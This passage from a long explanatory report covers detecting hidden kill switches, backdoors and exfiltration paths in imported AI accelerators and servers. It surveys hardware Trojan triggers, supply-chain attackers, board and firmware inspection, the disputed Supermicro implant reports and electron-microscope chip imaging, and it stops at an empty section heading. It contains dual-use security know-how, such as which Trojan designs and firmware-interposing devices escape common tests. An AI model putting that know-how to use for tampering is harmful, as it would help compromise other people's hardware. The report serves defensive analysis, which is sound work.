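# Detecting hidden kill switches and backdoors in imported AI chips

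## What a hidden kill switch or backdoor is and where it could sit in an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor for AI calculations, such as a data-center GPU, together with the memory packaged beside it. A few companies, most of them American, design the leading accelerators, and nearly every other country has to import them. A country that imports them from a rival will want to know whether an undisclosed feature could let someone abroad switch them off or read what runs on them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, roughly this question about its H20 chip.

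Such a buyer mostly fears kill switches, backdoors, and exfiltration paths. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable or degrade a chip. A backdoor is a concealed way to access or control a device without its owner's permission. An exfiltration path is a concealed route by which data leaves a device or its network. Any of them can be built from circuitry, software, or both.

Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how common hidden kill switches and backdoors are. John Hallman, a product manager for trust and security at the design-software company Siemens EDA, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that there were no publicly documented cases of anyone maliciously implanting a backdoor in hardware. He added that hardware companies are far more secretive than software companies, and that academic work has shown that such implants are very possible. The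 worry therefore rests mostly on laboratory demonstrations and on what a determined state could do.

### The parts of an accelerator

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which the company described in detail in 2026, shows how much there is to check. Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors on two dies, or single pieces of silicon. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 mm², about the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Together the dies cover about 1,600 mm², with about 210 million transistors per square millimeter.

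The dies do the calculating, and data normally has to be in readable form while they work on it. A hidden circuit in a die could halt the chip, slow it down or introduce small errors into its results, and an engineer could easily blame the slowness or errors on aging hardware. It could also copy encryption keys or model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The copied data would still have to reach the attacker, and a GPU die has no internet connection of its own. Rubin's links run to other GPUs (3,600 GB/s), the server's main processor (1,800 GB/s) and other devices in the server (up to 256 GB/s), so a leak through any of them would need help, or at least carelessness, somewhere between the GPU and the outside network. The circuit could instead leak data through a side channel, a physical by-product of computation such as power use or radio emissions, which someone nearby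 with the right equipment could read, usually slowly.

The memory stacks sit beside the dies and hold 288 gigabytes in all, with twelve memory chips in each stack. They add another 2.5 trillion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*, and most of these are in repeated storage cells. The stacks hold model weights and users' data while the accelerator runs. A hidden circuit in a stack's control logic could corrupt or withhold that data, which would disable the accelerator as surely as a fault in the processor. The circuit could hardly leak anything on its own, because the stack connects only to the processor. Companies other than the processor's designer make these stacks, so the buyer has more than one supplier to consider.

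The package is the base and cover that hold dies and stacks together, and its wiring carries all the traffic between them. An attacker could add an extra die, or replace an expected one, to gain access to that wiring. Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a package combining small dies from several vendors will largely be as secure as its least secure die.

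The package is mounted on a circuit board with power regulators, clocks and the memory chips that store firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. A hidden component on the board could cut the power or tamper with the firmware as it loads into the processor. Most servers also have a baseboard-management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators start, stop and repair the machine remotely, even while the main processor is off. A backdoor in this controller would let an outsider turn the server on or off and often replace its firmware.

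Traffic to the outside world goes through the network card, which makes it the natural exit for stolen data. The card could send out copies of the data it handles, mixed in with legitimate traffic. It could also stop forwarding traffic, and a thousand accelerators cannot train a large model without exchanging data. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that holds 72 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia also supplies the 36 main processors, the network cards and the data processing units (network cards with substantial processors of their own). A buyer who distrusts Nvidia's GPUs therefore has little reason to trust these other parts more.

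A kill switch or backdoor could also sit in the software. Firmware sets voltages and clock speeds and decides whether the chip starts at all. The vendor can change the firmware because it holds the key that approves new versions. The driver runs on the server's main processor and hands work to the GPU. Drivers usually have wide privileges, so a malicious one could refuse to run after a certain date or copy data before it reaches the GPU. Unlike circuitry, firmware and drivers can change after delivery, so an inspection doesn't cover later updates.

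Cutting an accelerator off from the internet protects much better against a leak than against a kill switch. A leak always needs a route out, but a timer can trigger a kill switch without any outside message.

### Trojans, triggers and payloads

A malicious change to the circuitry itself, made during design or manufacture, is called a hardware Trojan. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) sort the possible effects into changed function, degraded performance and leaked information. A kill switch falls under changed function if it stops the chip, or degraded performance if it only makes the chip perform worse.

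Most Trojans in the research literature have two components, a trigger and a payload. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) defines the trigger as the part that activates the Trojan and the payload as the part that then alters what the chip does. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) has about the simplest possible trigger, a few logic gates that monitor four wires and switch on when one particular combination of ones and zeros appears. If that combination is 1011 and the payload freezes the chip, the chip works normally until 1011 appears and then freezes.

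Four wires have only 16 combinations, so a tester would find the right one at once. The number doubles with each added wire, so 64 wires have 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. A trigger may also depend on a sequence over successive ticks of the chip's clock, a length of time or a physical condition, in which case trying every combination is not enough. Trippel and colleagues describe an attacker's ideal trigger as small, unlikely to fire by chance, and easy for the attacker but nobody else to set off. Semiconductor Engineering cites a 2016 demonstration at the University of Michigan, called A2, that needed as little as one gate.

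Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active. *Design for Assurance* (2023) leaves them out on the grounds that routine testing should expose them. That seems right for a Trojan that changes the chip's results, but much less convincing for one that steadily leaks information through a side channel, because all the chip's results would still be correct.

### Who could put it there

The designer has the best opportunity to insert a Trojan. Chip designers start from a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them, and turn it into a layout file, which draws every shape the factory is to print. A Trojan in the netlist is carried into the layout file and then into every chip of that model. Comparing a chip with its layout file won't reveal the Trojan, because the two match. The only trace is logic that serves no legitimate purpose, somewhere among billions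 of gates. "Designer" here includes the company whose name is on the chip, outside firms that license ready-made circuit blocks, makers of design software, and even a single disloyal employee. Putting the Trojan in every chip also increases the attacker's risk of discovery, since any customer anywhere might find it.

A factory receives the layout file and prints it through masks, which work like stencils. If the factory adds a Trojan, the silicon contains shapes that are not in the layout file, although *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) points out that natural variation between chips can mask their effects on measurements. The factory cannot enlarge the chip without the customer noticing, as Trippel and colleagues observe, so it has to fit any additions into gaps the designer left, usually within about three months. The Trojan ends up in every chip made with the altered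 masks, which might be the whole production run or only some batches.

Someone who intercepts goods in transit can target a single customer's shipment. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey written from the attacker's point of view, lists distribution as one of seven settings for an attack. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, holds that circuitry can be added inside a chip only before packaging, so an interceptor would be too late to do this. The interceptor can still swap the whole chip for a look-alike, add a component to the board or load different firmware. Comparing the tampered machine with one of the same model that came by another route may reveal the change. But the change may affect only a handful of machines out of thousands, so an inspector who opens only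 some of them could miss it.

Rekhi and colleagues rank these dangers, for Trojans inside the chip, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the designer, integrator (the party that combines the circuit blocks) and manufacturer all work together, the threat scores 10. Without the manufacturer it drops to 8, and without the designer to 6. The scores show only which threats are greater, not by how much. Removing the designer lowers the score more because a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, while a manufacturer has to add extra hardware, which is easier to detect. Matthew Hicks, one of the researchers behind A2, likewise told Semiconductor Engineering that inserting a Trojan in the design is a lot easier than doing so at the factory.

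### What a full check has to establish

Inspectors usually compare the delivered chip with a reference, which is a design file or chip they believe is clean (engineers call a trusted chip a golden chip). A full check has to establish both that the delivered chip matches the reference and that the reference is itself clean. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states both requirements for the case where the hardware designer is untrusted. It also divides the matching into two steps, checking that the silicon matches the claimed layout and that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist.

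Matching a chip against its layout file can reveal changes made by the factory or by someone who intercepted the chip, but not a Trojan that the designer put in the file itself. A chip with that Trojan would match the file perfectly. Comparing it with a second chip of the same model would not help either, because both would have the same Trojan.

Yet most published work on hardware Trojans is about matching a chip to its design, or at least assumes that the designer is honest. The reason is largely economic. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading-edge factory would cost $15 billion to $20 billion by 2020. That is more than most chip companies and even many states can pay, so companies design chips themselves and send them out for manufacture. In 2005 the US government named the untrusted factory as the most significant weakness in its microelectronics supply chain. Researchers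 took up that problem, in which the designer is the victim. Trippel and colleagues accordingly trust every step except fabrication. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) likewise starts from an original layout that is free of backdoors.

A second body of research assumes that the design itself may be compromised, usually through circuit blocks that the chip company buys from outside. It still assumes the defender has access to design information that an importing state lacks. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection*, for example, assumes that the defender is the chip's own designer and has the netlist of the final circuit. A state that buys accelerators from a rival gets a finished product in a sealed package, without the netlist or layout file unless the vendor agrees to provide them.

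Shakya and colleagues list seven combinations of untrustworthy parties. Their Model D fits a buyer of imported AI chips, because it treats the vendor of circuit blocks, the chip developer and the factory as suspect. They write that most people who buy chips off the shelf are in this position. When Baker and colleagues interviewed computer security specialists about states checking on one another, many said the situation differed from the ones they normally plan for. A high detection rate in a published experiment may well be genuine without showing that the method would catch a backdoor added by a dishonest designer.

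### Finding a backdoor and ruling one out

An inspector can prove that a chip has a backdoor by tracing one suspicious circuit to its effect, even if the rest of the chip remains unexamined. To rule out a backdoor, the inspector has to check every part of the chip that could contain one, every condition that might trigger it and every unit in the shipment.

A clean test result is reassuring only if the test could have caught the kind of Trojan the buyer suspects. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chip model contains a Trojan, and runs a test that would catch 80 percent of the Trojans it might contain, with no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2 percent. But if the buyer suspects the designer, and the test compares the chip with the designer's own layout file, it would catch none of the suspected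 Trojans, and the chance stays at 10 percent however carefully the laboratory works.

Nobody can also give the 80 percent figure with much confidence, because researchers test their methods on Trojans that they or their colleagues built. Shakya and colleagues complain that these "home-grown" Trojans may suit one detection method and give quite different results with another. They published a common set of test circuits to make comparisons fairer. Even so, a detection rate measured on known Trojans is at best a rough guide to how well a method would detect one that a well-funded state designed to escape it.

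### Hidden functions, flaws and documented features

An inspector may also find something suspicious and be unable to tell whether it is a Trojan or an honest design mistake. According to *Design for Assurance*, nobody can draw a sharp boundary between Trojans and mistakes that sit where tests rarely reach. Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that researchers disclosed in 2018 in a great many ordinary processors, came from techniques that engineers had long used to make chips faster. Maarten Bron of the security laboratory Riscure told Semiconductor Engineering that some people would call them unforeseen consequences and others backdoors. Either way, the circuitry is the same and an attacker can use it in the same way. Microscopes and measurements can show what a circuit does, but not why somebody put it there.

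A backdoor can also use functions that nobody conceals. Chips commonly have a manufacturing mode that gives engineers access to everything inside, and the company locks it before sale. Anyone who can unlock it has a backdoor, even though the technical manual may describe the mode. The vendor's ability to replace firmware is similar. Customers know about it and want it because they get security fixes that way.

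The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, may add another function of this sort. It would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips to stop smuggling to China, and under its toughest option a GPU would have to signal its location. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters maintain that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage they quote only rules out reading the law as requiring one, so a company could still build one.

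A foreign buyer would know about the location signal from the start, so it would not be hidden. It would still be a problem for the buyer, because the chip would be allowed to send messages out and the vendor could later change the firmware that controls them.

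## Inspecting servers and circuit boards, and the disputed Supermicro reports

The circuit board is the easiest part of an AI server to check. Its components are large enough to photograph, and an inspector can examine most of them without destroying anything. *FPIC* (2022), a paper on inspecting boards with cameras, points out that a board is open to tampering for longer than the inside of a chip, because an attacker can still alter it after it leaves the factory.

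The best-known allegation of hardware tampering also involves circuit boards. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips in servers from Supermicro, a Californian company. The companies involved denied it. Much of the argument since then has been about what an inspection would have found.

### How an inspection works

The inspector removes the covers and heat sinks and photographs both sides of the board. Software then finds each component in the pictures and checks its position and markings. Board factories already use this kind of check, called automated optical inspection, to catch faulty or missing parts.

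An X-ray comes next, because a server board has several layers of wiring and a camera shows only the outer two. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who toured board factories in China and described them in his talk *Modchips of the State*, says that X-rays would reveal a chip hidden between the layers or disguised as a simple part such as a resistor. According to *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023), X-rays can also detect defects that make a board fail or age early. Deliberately making a board age early would be a crude kill switch, and it might not require an extra chip.

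The inspector then checks every part against the bill of materials, the list of components that belong on the board. Only the manufacturer has the authoritative list, and a foreign buyer may not get it. *FPIC* mentions that software can compile a list from photographs, but that list would include anything an attacker had added. So the buyer also needs other boards of the same model, ideally from different sellers in different countries. Someone who tampered with one shipment probably didn't reach the others, so the inspector should look more closely at any part that appears on only some of the boards.

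Most such parts will turn out to be harmless. Rob Wood of the security consultancy NCC Group explains in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* (2018) that designers often leave room on a board for alternative components, because changing the parts list is cheaper than making a new board. When Sophia D'Antoine of River Loop Security took a Supermicro board apart, she found printed labels that didn't match the installed components and an unexpected part on a test pad. According to Hudson, an X-ray showed that the part was an inductor, which is just a coil of wire.

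Inspectors have other ways to detect when a board differs from boards of the same design. Wood suggests precise weighing, radio measurements and chemical analysis. The Register (2018) describes scanning a board for electromagnetic emissions that no listed part should produce. *Parasitic Circus* (2024), a paper on checking boards without a trusted sample, cites work that verifies a board by the way its power wiring reflects an electrical signal. Inspectors can use an unusual reading only to decide where to look more closely.

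Firmware needs a separate check because a board with the right parts can still run the wrong code. The baseboard-management controller, for instance, usually loads its firmware from a small memory chip. A technician can remove that chip, read it and compare the contents with a known good copy to detect changes. Wood considers this easy to do in an audit.

Reading the memory chip's contents doesn't catch a device that sits between the chip and the controller and changes the data as it passes, because the stored copy stays unchanged. Hudson adds that a technician's reader requests data in a different pattern from the controller, so the device may never activate during the test. Recording the signals at the memory chip while the server starts doesn't help either, because the data is changed further along the wire. The inspector would have to probe the controller's connections, which are underneath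 it and much harder to reach. Some high-security sites replace the memory chips with ones they have programmed themselves, but Hudson warns that this doesn't necessarily work, because the device could change the data from the new chips too.

The last step is to run the server on an isolated network and record everything it sends. Wood thinks this is probably the easiest way to catch an implant of the kind Bloomberg described, because most malicious software eventually contacts its operator. But an implant can stay silent until it receives a particular message, as researchers demonstrated with a hard-drive controller in 2012, and a kill switch may never need to send anything. Hudson points out that an implant could also pass its work to the server's main processor, which could send stolen data out with ordinary traffic.

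### What an inspection misses

All these steps can reveal an added or swapped part, but they show almost nothing about the inside of a genuine chip. They may not even show that a chip is genuine. Hudson says, for example, that an X-ray wouldn't necessarily distinguish real chips for serial connections from counterfeits with the same markings but completely different circuitry. *Hardware implants*, a Securing Hardware page apparently by Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware-security specialist whom Bloomberg had quoted, gives a similar example. It asks whether readers can tell a simple logic chip from a tiny programmable computer that does the same job while also recording the last 1,024 bits it handled. The page expresses less confidence than Hudson does about detecting disguised parts, because many of the capacitors on a board are large metal cylinders, and one with something extra inside might still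 look like a capacitor on an X-ray.

An AI accelerator is much harder to inspect than either. An X-ray of its package might reveal an extra die, but it won't reveal a few altered gates among hundreds of billions of transistors.

An inspector also can't expect to find a change in the board's official design. Wood argues that if an attacker modifies an existing board, a trained eye will see the connecting wires. But a change made to the design before manufacture is largely undetectable to anyone without the original design files. As with a Trojan in a chip's layout file, comparison doesn't help, because the bill of materials and every other seller's boards include the extra part too. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) classifies malicious circuits for this situation, including a type of alteration that adds no components.

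False alarms also take up a lot of time. Securing Hardware notes that manufacturers often put two pieces of silicon in one package for legitimate reasons, such as combining a small processor with its memory, and that inexperienced observers mistake this for an implant. Some real modifications are meant to prevent counterfeiting or to get around that prevention, not to spy.

Wood therefore advises companies not to commission a detailed forensic teardown unless a server is already behaving strangely. He expects that without a symptom to investigate, the work would be inconclusive and far too expensive. A state about to buy thousands of accelerators from a rival has more reason than an ordinary company to pay for a teardown, but spending more would not make the result conclusive.

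### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

According to DCD's *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*, Bloomberg alleged that Amazon found chips the size of a grain of rice on Supermicro boards while it was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a company that used the boards. Bloomberg also alleged that Amazon told the FBI, and that Apple found such chips in the summer of 2015 and later removed its Supermicro servers.

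Hudson's talk quotes further allegations that operatives from a unit of the Chinese army inserted the chips during manufacture, and that almost 30 companies were affected, including a major bank and government contractors. The chips were supposedly connected to the baseboard-management controller. In one case, according to a person who said they had seen pictures, the chips were thin enough to fit between the layers of the board.

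Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources for its Supermicro report, including six current and former national security officials, three senior people at Apple and two at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Readers can't tell how many of them had seen a chip themselves rather than heard about one from someone else.

The experts Bloomberg named criticized its reporting. According to ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*, FitzPatrick was uncomfortable with it and said that the attack Bloomberg described didn't make sense. Days later, Bloomberg published another article, based on Yossi Appleboum's account of a different implant, in a network connector. Appleboum told ServeTheHome he was angry about how Bloomberg had presented his account. He had told Bloomberg that the problem affected many manufacturers, and that somebody had probably tampered with the servers on their way to the data center.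 Wood suggests that someone mistook the connector's ordinary signal-conditioning parts for an implant.

### The denials and the audit

Apple and Amazon both issued specific denials. Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. Bloomberg had written that 7,000 Supermicro servers handled data for Topsy, a company Apple had bought, but Apple put the number at about 2,000. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that it had got there by accident.

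Steve Schmidt, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned one outside security report on Elemental, which identified no modified chips. He said the report recommended other security improvements and that Amazon made the critical ones before the purchase closed. He added that Bloomberg had admitted it never saw the report.

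The companies had a motive to deny a breach, but they were publicly traded and made detailed statements of fact. They would have been in serious trouble if documents or former employees had later contradicted them.

The first government statements supported the companies. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms' China hack denials* (2018). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said much the same of Apple's and Amazon's assessments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US and UK Governments Back Denial of Supermicro Story*. Neither agency claimed much independent knowledge or said it had opened any servers.

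Other officials went a little further. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said "we've seen no evidence" of manipulation, and the National Security Agency (NSA) said the report had left it "befuddled". Both remarks come from a selection that Supermicro (2021) later published in its own defense. Business Insider reported that Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had also seen no supporting evidence. An agency protecting an investigation might keep quiet, but it would more naturally say "no comment" than issue a string of denials.

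After Apple demanded a retraction, Bloomberg said that it stood by the story and was confident in its reporting and sources, as Fortune's *Apple demands Bloomberg retract Chinese hardware hacking story* (2018) reports.

Supermicro hired an outside firm to look for the chips, and announced on December 11, 2018 that the firm had found no evidence of malicious hardware. ServeTheHome's *Supermicro CEO Letter and 3rd Party Investigation Find No Hardware Hack* reprints the company's letter. The investigators tested a "representative sample" that included the type of board in Bloomberg's pictures, boards bought by companies in the article and some newer boards. In *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, Menn (2018) reported that a person familiar with the work told Reuters the firm was Nardello & Co.

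The audit is real evidence against tampering on every board of those types, but much weaker evidence against tampering aimed at a few customers, because a sample can easily miss a handful of altered boards among many thousands. Several ServeTheHome readers pointed this out immediately. Supermicro didn't publish the report, so outsiders don't know how many boards the firm examined, where they came from or whether anyone X-rayed them. *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that the company would give customers some details on request.

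By then the allegation had hurt Supermicro. Its shares fell more than 40 percent after the article, and in December they were still about 20 percent below their September peak. The company later moved manufacturing out of China because its customers were worried.

### Whether such an implant could work

Hardware researchers mostly agreed that somebody could build such a thing. Theo Markettos, a hardware-security researcher at Cambridge, wrote in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* that the story "seems to pass the sniff test", but complained that it contained few facts and much supposition. Wood reached the same view from his experience investigating factory breaches.

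One of the main disputes was over the chip's size. The Register argued that the pictured chip was too small to hold the logic and data for a useful backdoor. Securing Hardware agrees that a complete computer the size of a pencil point is far-fetched, but argues that a chip that small could subvert a larger computer already on the board. This argument seems stronger, because the baseboard-management controller is such a computer and can reach nearly everything else in the server.

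Supermicro had argued that its boards were too complex for an outsider to attach a working device without full knowledge of the design, which it kept secret even from most of its own staff. In response, Hudson built one without that knowledge, relying on the fact that the memory chips on these boards are standard parts with public data sheets. His device interfered with the controller's startup and printed a message to show it had worked. It was larger than the part it would have to imitate, and on real hardware it worked about once in 80 attempts. He considers both to be engineering problems, and a state could put more effort into solving them than one researcher did.

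Getting such a device into a factory's output would be much harder than building it. Adding wiring means altering the files that guide drilling and etching. Hudson expects the factory's optical inspection to catch that, because it compares each layer with the intended drawing. A part between the layers would also have to leave the board's electrical behavior unchanged, or the factory's probes would detect it. A factory that makes a popular model rarely knows which customer will get which board, so the attacker has to alter far more boards than needed and hope that no customer notices. Securing Hardware describes a scenario in which ten million altered boards all contact the same server, and says it has no solution.

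In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), security writer Bruce Schneier called the attack plausible but did not believe the report, partly because there are easier ways to put a backdoor in network equipment and partly because someone would already have published a photograph of the chip if it existed. The picture in Bloomberg's article was an illustration, and one engineer identified the component in it as a radio part from a cell phone, which does not belong on a server board.

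An early analysis on the website Lawfare had also found the attack plausible. It predicted independent confirmation within a few weeks, since so many companies would now be testing their servers. That was a sensible prediction, but when Fleishman wrote in December, no other news outlet or security researcher had confirmed the claims.

### The 2021 report and what would settle the matter

On February 12, 2021, Bloomberg published a longer history of the subject. According to DCD, it alleged that in 2010 the US Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards. Officials supposedly kept these servers away from classified networks but left many of them running so that the Chinese government wouldn't realize it had been discovered. Bloomberg also described a similar incident at Intel in 2014 and an FBI investigation, begun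 in 2012, that monitored a small group of Supermicro employees. It did not accuse Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

This time Bloomberg named some of its sources, including a former chief information officer of NASA and a security executive, formerly of Cisco and Microsoft, who said the US Air Force had briefed him about a chip. A briefing shows that someone in government took the matter seriously, but the person briefed is still repeating what others have said. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) reported that Matt Tait, a security specialist at the University of Texas, objected to the "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Hackett also noticed that Bloomberg hadn't tried to strengthen its earlier claims about Apple and Amazon.

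Supermicro called the article a mishmash of old and inaccurate allegations, and said the US government had never contacted it about any such investigation. It acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question it couldn't verify. Supermicro also quoted the NSA as unable to confirm that the incident, or the response Bloomberg described, had occurred. China also denied the allegations, and called them an attempt to discredit the country and its companies, according to CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*.

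The new report persuaded Schneier (2021), a prominent doubter, who wrote in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* that he seemed to have been wrong in 2018. Some of his readers replied that his original doubts were correct.

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that an implant like the one Bloomberg described can be built, and Hudson's demonstration makes this hard to deny. The second is that someone put one in Supermicro's servers. This remains in dispute, because the testimony for it is anonymous and second-hand and there are detailed public denials. The third is that someone has publicly shown such an implant. Nobody had done so by February 2021, when Hackett was still asking why no spy chip had turned up.

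A single altered board could settle whether the alleged tampering happened, if its owner could document where it had been since manufacture. Otherwise, someone could solder a chip to an old board and present it as evidence. Independent laboratories would X-ray the board beside an ordinary one of the same model, trace the extra part's connections, open the part and record what it did while the server ran. Government files would also help, and a laboratory report with photographs would be far more convincing than a memo recording a suspicion.

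No comparable test could prove that the alleged tampering never happened. The audit would be stronger evidence if Supermicro published the number, age and origin of the boards, and Bloomberg could help by identifying the models and batches it believes were affected. A computing-cluster administrator who commented on Markettos's article estimated that servers normally leave a data center after three to five years. Boards that big companies were using in 2015 should therefore have reached the second-hand market by about 2020, where any curious researcher could buy one. That makes the original claim about almost 30 companies hard to believe, but it does much less to rule out a small operation in which investigators quietly collected the evidence.

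### Cases with firmer evidence

The evidence that the United States tampered with equipment in transit is stronger than the Supermicro testimony because it comes from the NSA's own descriptions of its work. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describe how the agency intercepted shipments of computer equipment, including Cisco network switches. Hudson recounts that NSA staff opened the boxes, installed implants, resealed the packaging and sent the goods on to unsuspecting customers. A leaked NSA catalog listed a hardware implant for Dell servers and another that fitted inside a network socket.

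Hudson thinks intercepting shipments suits a spy agency much better than corrupting a factory. The implant goes only to the target, and if the target finds it, almost anyone who handled the shipment could be responsible. Board inspection also works best against this kind of tampering, provided the inspector opens the right server. Wood recommends varying suppliers and shipping routes to make it harder for an attacker to predict which shipments to intercept.

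More recently, in August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The Nation carried the report as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which attributes it to two people with direct knowledge and says the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025) says the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, which came from Dell and Supermicro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. US law enforcement has tracked other goods this way for decades (Fortune, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, 2025).

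Reuters also reported that resellers had found and removed some of the trackers. This is unsurprising, since a tracker is a separate object that has to send out a radio signal, and someone who opens the server can find it. A tracker can't switch off a GPU or read its data. But the case shows that a government will hide hardware in an AI server when it has access to the shipment and a reason to do so, and a foreign buyer will reasonably wonder what other hardware might be hidden there.

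The United States has also had concerns about imported hardware. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Department of Homeland Security had led an investigation, "Operation Red Sunset", into Bitmain, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's bitcoin-mining machines. Investigators wanted to know whether anyone could control the machines remotely to spy or to disrupt the American power grid, according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025). They reportedly tested machines at ports, took apart the chips and examined the code (Bitcoin Magazine, *Bitcoin miner Bitmain faces federal investigation over national security issues*). Bitmain denied that it could control the machines remotely and said it knew of no such investigation.

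A state importing AI accelerators would have to do something similar, since mining machines are also racks of specialized chips that a foreign company designs and supplies software for. The most concrete evidence of a kill switch in mining machines dates from 2017, when Bitcoin Magazine reported that some of Bitmain's machines contained code that would allow a remote shutdown. An inspector looking only for extra parts on the board would have missed this code. Bitmain said the feature was meant to deter theft, and later patched it.

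## Imaging the silicon and comparing it with the design

An inspector has to look at a chip's circuitry to find out whether somebody has altered it. The usual instrument is a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which forms images with an electron beam and can show features as small as a few nanometers. The inspector opens the package, exposes the silicon and photographs it piece by piece, and software compares the photographs with the chip's layout file. The comparison can reveal changes the factory made, but not a Trojan the designer put in the layout file.

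The work also destroys the chip, so the inspector can only examine a sample and has to assume that the chips in the data center are the same.

### From the package to a picture

A chip's transistors sit at the surface of a piece of silicon, with layers of metal wiring above them and bare silicon below. An inspector can approach them from either side.

Working from the front of the chip, technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each before removing it. This shows the whole circuit, but it is slow. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues say in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* that fully reconstructing a circuit this way takes tens of chips, because technicians ruin many samples before they find the right recipe for removing the layers.

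Reaching the transistors from the back is easier because technicians only have to thin the silicon, instead of removing several materials. Vashistha and colleagues cut the chip out of a smart card, dissolved the resin around it with acid and polished the silicon down to 1 or 2 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). A die is never quite flat, and its curvature changes during polishing, so the machine has to keep measuring the surface and adjusting.

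Technicians then image the chip from the back with an electron microscope. At 5 kilovolts, the beam shows the transistor regions, and at 10 kilovolts it goes deep enough to show some of the wiring too. Technicians also choose how much of the chip each picture covers and how long the beam stays on each point, which determine how long the job takes. For a die 1.5 millimeters square, Vashistha and colleagues list times from 6 seconds to more than 265 hours, or 11 days. The fastest pictures are too blurred to show a changed logic gate, while the slowest contain more detail than the comparison needs. The imaging time needed therefore depends on how small a change the inspector wants to catch.

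Software then stitches the pictures together and lays the layout file over the result. In the best public test of the whole procedure, Puschner and colleagues found that shifting, rotating and scaling the file did not fully align it with the image. Small stitching errors had distorted the image of the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid, which they also had to correct to keep the software from comparing cells with the wrong neighbors.

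Digital chips consist mostly of standard cells, which are small, ready-made logic blocks. The designer picks them from a library, typically of a few hundred types, and repeats them up to millions of times. The layout file gives the type and position of every cell. To find replaced cells, the software cuts each cell out of the image, compares it with a sample picture of its type, and flags any mismatch for a person to check. Designers also put filler cells, which contain no logic, into the gaps. If the image shows a logic cell where the file has a filler, someone has added that logic cell.

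### What the transistor layer leaves out

Almost any Trojan that adds or replaces logic changes the transistor layer. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists several such changes, including swapping one kind of gate for another, adding an input to a gate and doubling a gate's size. Vashistha and colleagues conclude that the only Trojans that leave this layer unchanged are those that wear a chip out early, for example through a thinned wire. They would use aging tests and measurements of electrical current to detect these.

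That conclusion seems too generous. Changing a connection between two existing cells alters what the chip does without altering a transistor, and Vashistha and colleagues mention earlier work on Trojans made by rerouting. Designers also often scatter unused spare cells across a chip so that they can fix late mistakes by changing only the wiring, as Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues explain in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. A dishonest factory could connect those spares too. A photograph of the transistor layer would still show every cell exactly where the design file puts it.

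Puschner and colleagues photographed only the transistor layer, so their results apply to added and replaced cells but not to rerouted connections. To rule out rerouted connections, an inspector also has to image the wiring, which has more than a dozen layers in a large processor.

### A test with forty changes

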